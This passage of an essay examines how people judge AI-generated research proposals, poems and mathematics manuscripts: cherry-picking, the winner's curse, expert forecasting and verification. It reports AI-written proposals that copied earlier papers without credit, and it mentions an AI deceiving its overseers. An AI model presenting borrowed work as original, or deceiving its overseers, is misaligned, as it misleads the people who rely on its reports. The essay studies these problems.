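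Novelty should be easier than effectiveness to judge from a proposal, since judging it doesn't require an experiment. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested this by asking 13 experts to assume that AI-written documents were copies and look for the originals. The experts examined 36 new proposals made with Si's software, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers.

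The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. This confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share was 36% including cases where the authors did not reply. None of these documents credited its source.

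One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example proposal from Si's team. Its reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, compared with an average of 4.85 for AI proposals. It has the same steps as a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, with new names for the parts. For example, the proposal uses "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a phrase that resembles the wording of the pseudo-profound sentences that students rated.

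Experts who expect copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points. The confirmed figure already reflects those corrections. The study's larger weakness is that the experts examined no human proposals. Without that comparison, the 24% doesn't show that the model borrows more than people do, and Si's reviewers often remarked that the human ideas combined known techniques. The study's clearer finding is that reviewers often miss a source when they aren't looking for one.

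Software also missed copied ideas when Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested several detection methods.

| Method | Share of copies caught |
|---|---|
| Language model that sees the proposal and its source | 89% |
| Language model that searches a database of papers | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
| Language model relying on memory | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 33% (GPT-4o) |
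| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | 0 of 36 |

The language models could recognize a copy when given the original, but they often failed to find the original themselves. Each test copy came from a single paper, so a proposal that blends several papers would probably be harder to catch. The software that produced Si's proposals ran a similar search, which removed only about 1% of the proposals.

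### Why looking new is weak evidence

A reader finds an idea novel when they haven't seen it before. The idea may be new and good, it may come from a paper the reader doesn't know, or it may be missing from the literature because it doesn't work. Scientists seldom publish failures, so a direction that several groups have tried and abandoned can look unexplored.

Suppose a researcher reads 100 proposals. Fifty repeat work they know, 20 repeat work they don't know, 20 are new but would fail, and 10 are new and would succeed. Rejecting everything familiar raises the share of good ideas from 10% to 20%. Four out of five of the remaining ideas still repeat earlier work or would fail, and choosing the most surprising of them could easily favour the ones that would fail.

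In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated hypotheses less like their own as more novel but less likely to be true. When they considered adopting an idea, they gave its likelihood of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty.

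Si's reviewers, by contrast, gave most weight to novelty and excitement. Bao's scientists were judging ideas for their own research, and may have been more careful because they would have to do the work. But they also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. A curator who picks this way is less likely to choose something absurd, but more likely to hear their own opinion repeated, as janus did. The scientists' probability estimates were also opinions, because nobody tested the hypotheses.

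*HindSight* (2026) scores research ideas by what was published later instead of by opinion. An idea scores high if it closely matches an influential paper that came out afterwards, and zero if it matches nothing. Language models that judged the same ideas overvalued those that merely sounded novel. The measure is biased towards ideas that became popular, and a correct idea that nobody pursued would score zero.

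### Whether experts can foresee results

A more direct test is to ask experts which of two methods will work better, then compare their answers with the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this with 45 pairs of methods from published papers. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). They often favored mathematically complex methods that didn't work.

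Taking only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but those experts were picked after their answers had been scored. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best would average about 69%. The pairs were also hard, since both methods in each pair had appeared in published papers. An experienced researcher can probably still tell a sensible proposal from a hopeless one.

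Feedback seems to help, as it did in the trivia tournament. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and let it search for related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs that the experts had judged. It did about as well (63.6%) on 33 comparisons built from the projects that Si's participants had carried out, though both samples are small. Most researchers see far fewer results than the model was trained on, and seldom learn what would have happened to the ideas they turned down.

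Asking more colleagues may not help much if they share the same taste. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which show visitors two versions of a web page to find out which does better. The experts agreed with one another fairly often but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Their errors overlapped so much that the 15 experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The study covered web pages, but it gives some reason for caution about using agreement to judge research ideas.

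Some fields have little besides expert judgment for evaluating research ideas. One is AI safety, where experiments often can't settle which of two proposals was better. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only judgments they felt strongly about. On the final 92 pairs, the estimated agreement among researchers was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time. This shows that experienced people can reach a shared view after discussion, but nobody knows how often that view is correct.

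### Is checking easier than finding?

A commenter on janus's "Simulators" essay argued that most interesting problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even if finding one takes an enormous amount of time. The commenter thought it likely, though unproven, that checking solutions to these problems really is easier than finding them. If so, people will soon notice a wrong solution, and Goodhart's law does little damage unless the AI is trying to deceive them.

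For some tasks the argument is clearly right. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* makes the same point with sudoku. An unreliable generator is acceptable for such problems because the curator can discard every wrong answer, however good it looks.

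Research ideas can take much longer to test than to propose. In Si's study, participants needed 5.5 hours to write a proposal, and others needed about 100 hours to test one. Finding an idea that works can take longer still. If one idea in ten works, finding it by trial takes about 1,000 hours, while checking that idea alone takes 100. But a curator who can test only one idea has to choose it by how it looks before testing it. The test can show that the choice was bad, but not which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

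It is also easier to show that a proposal is a copy than to show that it is new. Producing the original is enough to prove copying, which is why the language models did so well when they had both texts. To establish that a proposal is new, someone has to search everything that might contain it. Similarly, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike explains that a person can confirm a bug much more easily once a model has pointed it out. But confirming every bug on a list doesn't show that the program has no others. Much of what a curator wants to know about a text is hard to confirm for the same reason, such as whether it has no errors or leaves out nothing important.

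A machine-checked proof avoids the difficulty because it contains everything the checker needs. The program checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof, so anyone can confirm those OpenAI mathematics manuscripts that came with such proofs. Someone could generate a million attempts and keep one that passes, with no risk that eloquence influenced the choice. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether it was worth proving.

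Cheaper experiments may bring some other research closer to this. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small experiments. Other AI agents then ran all of them, including those that the proposing model ranked last. Each experiment took minutes to run, and a set of five cost about $15, including the cost of proposing them. At that price, a curator can check every idea instead of choosing one. But these tests are much smaller than Si's projects and can only suggest whether a direction deserves a larger study.

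In 38% of cases, a model's top choice out of five experiments was also the one that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the model had written first did about as well, so the model's own choice added little. No people ranked the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether a human researcher would have chosen better.

Kanke's results also show how an easy check can become a proxy. Each model decided in advance what result would count as a success. In one case, four experiments tested the same question and all supported the hypothesis, but one failed because its test required a difference of 8 percentage points and the others required only 5. Across the study, 25% of the soundly run experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52% of those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models set stricter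 tests and also proposed most of the non-obvious ideas that went beyond the paper. A curator who kept only the experiments that passed would therefore have favoured models that set easier tests and lost many of the more original ideas.

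## How a picked sample misleads its audience and its picker

When a researcher chooses one of a model's twenty proposals, someone who sees only that one may think it is typical of the model's work. The researcher knows about the other nineteen but can also be misled, because the proposal that looks best usually looks better than it is.

### Picked poems and random poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured how readers react to picked and unpicked text. They gave GPT-2, a base model OpenAI announced in 2019, the first two lines of poems by professional writers such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations. Some readers saw the continuation the two researchers agreed was best, while others saw one chosen at random from the same batch.

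Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, and each pair had a human poem and a GPT-2 poem with the same opening. In one group, 185 people tried to tell which was which and could earn €0.50 for getting it right. Another 384 people chose the poem they liked more.

| Average out of 10 pairs | Random GPT-2 poems | Picked GPT-2 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Reader identified the origin correctly | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Reader preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

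Guessing would give 5 in either row. Picking therefore removed about three quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing, but only about a quarter of their preference for the human poem. GPT-2 often repeated itself or suddenly changed the subject, and a person can throw out such poems at a glance. The rest may pass for human without being as good as Angelou's. The researchers picked the poems they thought best, not the ones they thought most human, so making the sample seem more human was probably a by-product.

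The article's subtitle, which says people can't tell AI poetry from human poetry, holds only for the picked poems. Even with those, readers may have had a slight ability to tell the difference, since 5.37 is only just within the range of chance. An earlier experiment in the article used only picked poems, paired with the work of amateurs, and readers were right 50.2% of the time. If the researchers had stopped there, GPT-2 would have received credit for their selection.

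Köbis and Mossink don't say how many poems each pick came from. They warn that choosing which outputs to test gives researchers a new way to influence their results, and they suggest letting other participants pick instead. They also mention that critics accused *The Economist* of cherry-picking because its interview with GPT-2 included only the most coherent and funniest replies.

### Samples published with the number of tries

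OpenAI was more open about its picking in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2. The post showed eight samples and gave the number of tries for each. A news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes took 10 tries, while an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. Of the other five, three came on the first try, one on the second and one on the fifth, for a total of 70 tries.

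These numbers make the samples much more informative, but they can be read in two ways. If OpenAI stopped at the first good speech, 25 tries suggest that about 4% of GPT-2's attempts were good, though any true rate from 0.1% to 14% would fit. A success on the first try rules out only rates below about 2.5%. If OpenAI instead wrote 25 speeches and kept the best, we would know how strongly it selected but not how many of the other 24 were also good.

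The post also acknowledges "some meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote, because its writers chose by hand which samples to show. A count of tries for each prompt leaves out the prompts that produced nothing worth showing. No single number would describe the selection in a text like "Language Ex Machina", whose curator made a new choice at every paragraph.

The number of tries doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The sample that took five tries, a homework essay on the causes of the American Civil War, quotes Thomas Jefferson as saying in 1791 that the Constitution suits only a moral and religious people. John Adams wrote that in 1798. Whoever picked the essay presumably wanted convincing student writing, and a misattributed quotation doesn't make it less convincing.

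### What one good sample tells a reader

Suppose a model writes a good sample one time in 25, and someone publishes a good one without saying how they got it. A reader who tries the model once has a 96% chance of getting a poor sample, and one who tries it five times has an 82% chance of getting only poor samples.

Suppose the reader doesn't know whether the sample came from this weak model or from a strong one that writes a good sample half the time, and thinks both equally likely. How much the sample should change the reader's mind depends on how many samples the publisher generated before showing the best one.

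| Tries | Strong model produces a good sample | Weak model produces a good sample | Chance that the good sample came from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 18% | 84% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% | Just over 50% |

A text that would be strong evidence of a good model as a first try is almost worthless as evidence if it was the best of 100. A reader who doesn't know the number of tries can conclude only that the model can write something this good, and learns very little about its other samples. Publishers who made a single try have a good reason to mention it, so when they don't, the reader should probably assume there were several.

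### Readers of unpicked text from newer models

GPT-2 needed a human editor to pass for human, but later models often don't. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, used poems that ChatGPT wrote in the style of famous poets, without picking the best ones. Across 16,340 judgments, readers were more likely to judge the AI poems human-written than the poems by human poets. They also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find simple poems easier to understand and mistake the difficulty of human poems for machine incoherence.

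The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the poems differently in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). The two results are compatible because tuning has already selected for text that ordinary readers like, and an expert may dislike the same qualities.

A smaller test, *Creating a digital poet* (2026), used randomly drawn poems from a model that had been through a poetry workshop. Fifty humanities students and graduates judged 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human poems to be written by humans. With 150 judgments of each kind, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

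Picking may make text more appealing even when readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an experiment with haiku by people, haiku by AI alone, and AI haiku with human intervention. Participants couldn't tell human haiku from AI haiku, but they rated the AI haiku with human intervention the most beautiful. This evidence is only suggestive, because human intervention can involve more than picking.

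When readers aren't told how many tries a sample from a current model took, they can misjudge how often the model's answers are right. They are probably misled little about whether a machine could have written the text, but accuracy matters more to anyone who plans to rely on the model.

### The winner's curse

Curators know how many samples they read, but they can still misjudge the one they pick. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

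The forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate of their value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85, entirely because of these errors.

Samples from a language model differ in quality, so picking usually helps. Suppose a sample's apparent quality is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Because quality and error contribute equally to the variation, half of the picked sample's apparent lead over the mean is real on average.

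| Samples read | How far above average the winner looks | How far above average it is | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

In the table, true quality keeps rising as the curator reads more samples. Someone who reads 100 gets a better text than someone who reads 10, and there is no crossover at which further samples do harm. But the error in the curator's estimate of the winner's quality also grows as they read more.

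The general formula, which Hu and Tang (2026) give in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, is

overestimate = (1 − h²) · σ · cₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of apparent quality, h² is the share of its variance that comes from true quality, and cₙ is again the average height of the best of n draws. For the best of 10 in the table, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54, or 1.09.

The formula also implies that worse judges are more impressed by the samples they pick. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the best of 10 looks 4.87 units above average but is only 0.49 above. If they have a standard deviation of one third, it looks 1.62 above average and is 1.46 above. So when one sample seems far better than the rest, the sample may be extraordinary or the judgment may be erratic.

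The overestimate also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because luck is then less likely to decide which one is picked (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler, 2007). For example, a curator who finds one correct proof among nine pages of nonsense has little reason to worry about overestimating it.

### When the overestimate matters

If the curator only wants the best of the ten samples, the overestimate is harmless, because correcting it by subtracting the same amount from every sample's score, or by halving every lead, doesn't change the ranking. The overestimate becomes a problem when the curator compares the winner with something outside the batch.

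Suppose a colleague has written a draft that is 1.5 units better than the model's average, and the curator knows this because the colleague has checked it carefully. The best of ten samples looks 2.18 units better than average, so the curator discards the colleague's draft for a text that is typically only 1.09 units better than average. Overestimating the picked sample can also lead a curator to publish a text that needed another revision, or to skip a check because the text seems too good to need one.

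Comparisons between models or prompts go wrong in the same way. If a curator reads 100 outputs from one prompt and 10 from an equally good prompt, the best of the 100 will usually be more impressive than the best of the 10. The curator may then conclude that the first prompt is better, when the difference came only from reading more outputs.

One correction is to shrink the winner's lead before making such comparisons. Smith and Winkler do this with a Bayesian method that estimates how much the options really differ and pulls each estimate towards the average accordingly. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a similar article that its author co-wrote, published a year later. In the worked example, the method would halve the winner's lead. A curator rarely knows the right fraction, but can estimate it roughly by checking how many of a few past picks held up.

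### Why a second look often fails

A curator who doubts a pick may reread it and find it as good as before. The second reading adds little evidence that the pick is good, because the same person is reacting to the same text. If a confident tone hid an error the first time, it will probably hide it again.

A curator may have overrated a draft because they were tired or because it followed three dull ones, and rereading it the next day can correct for that. But a lasting taste for eloquence affects every reading equally.

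A fresh judge is more useful because their errors didn't influence which text won. In the worked example, a second person whose errors are independent of the curator's will rate the curator's pick from the ten at 1.09 on average, which is correct. This works only if the second person hasn't heard the curator's opinion, and one person's judgment is still noisy. Averaging the two ratings would give 1.63, which is too high because it includes the curator's inflated rating.

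People also share many weaknesses, such as the crowd workers' tendency to overlook errors in assertive answers. Suppose half of the variance in the curator's errors comes from tastes that the fresh judge shares. The best of ten will then look 1.63 units above average to the fresh judge, so the second opinion reveals only half of the overestimate. A colleague with different training may help more than one who thinks like the curator. Looking up a date helps even more, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

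A curator choosing something reusable, such as a prompt, can also test it on new samples. They run the winning prompt again and judge the first result. If it is much worse than the result that won, luck or selection accounts for a good part of the difference.

### Self-improvement loops that overstate their progress

Hu and Tang measured how far a score falls when new tests replace the ones used for selection. In their experiments, a small language model rewrote its own instructions to get better at sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests, or solving school-level word problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and software scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After up to 20 rounds, the researchers compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions that had played no part in the selection.

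With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded the model's real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A score based on 16 questions depends heavily on luck, and the loop kept whichever version had scored well by luck. On the banking task, the scores with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could be chance.

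Newer models and better starting points didn't remove the problem. When the researchers started Qwen3.5-4B from instructions that already worked well, loops with 16 questions showed apparent gains of 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on banking requests, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. Most rewrites of these instructions were harmful, so the loop was choosing whichever bad rewrite scored best by chance.

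Hu and Tang also tested more cautious rules for accepting a new version, including a Bayesian one that discounted lucky scores. None reliably improved final accuracy over whole runs. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic, since knowing that a winner's score is too high doesn't reveal a better option. Larger test sets improved final accuracy on question sorting, but not on the word problems.

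The researchers scored the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as a run with 16 questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so an unbiased check can be too imprecise to show whether anything improved.

The comparison with a human curator is incomplete. The loop's errors came from having too few questions, and adding more reduced them, but a curator who prefers assertive prose won't lose that preference by reading more of it.

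### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In July 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If the model had solved one problem in eleven, for example, the ten solutions would have taken about 110 attempts and cost up to $220,000.

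OpenAI's next release included that missing number. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it posted results for about 9% of them. This is a high rate for open research problems, and readers can judge it because they know about the other 3,600. The rate applies only to problems like the ones OpenAI chose, and some of the 372 results are partial advances.

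The count of 722 manuscripts is less useful, because several manuscripts can belong to one problem. Each problem has about two on average, so counting manuscripts would almost double the apparent number of successes.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on the same construction. The three are 0.4% of the release, but this counts only the errors people found in one day, so it is a minimum. The manuscripts also don't fail independently, since one sign error led to all three withdrawals.

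The number of attempts also matters. If 1% of the roughly 3,600 unsuccessful attempts had ended in a wrong proof that looked right, about 36 wrong proofs could have passed a quick reading and joined the real results. OpenAI's figures don't include the actual rate. OpenAI warns in its notes that results without a formal version may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

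The number of attempts doesn't matter for the manuscripts that came with machine-checked proofs. For the others, readers still depend on mathematicians to find the mistakes.

OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 results. Readers can't tell from this small selection whether the model usually reasons that way. Outsiders can check every manuscript, but TechSpot notes that they can't run the model, so they can't test whether it would again make progress on one in eleven problems in a new set.
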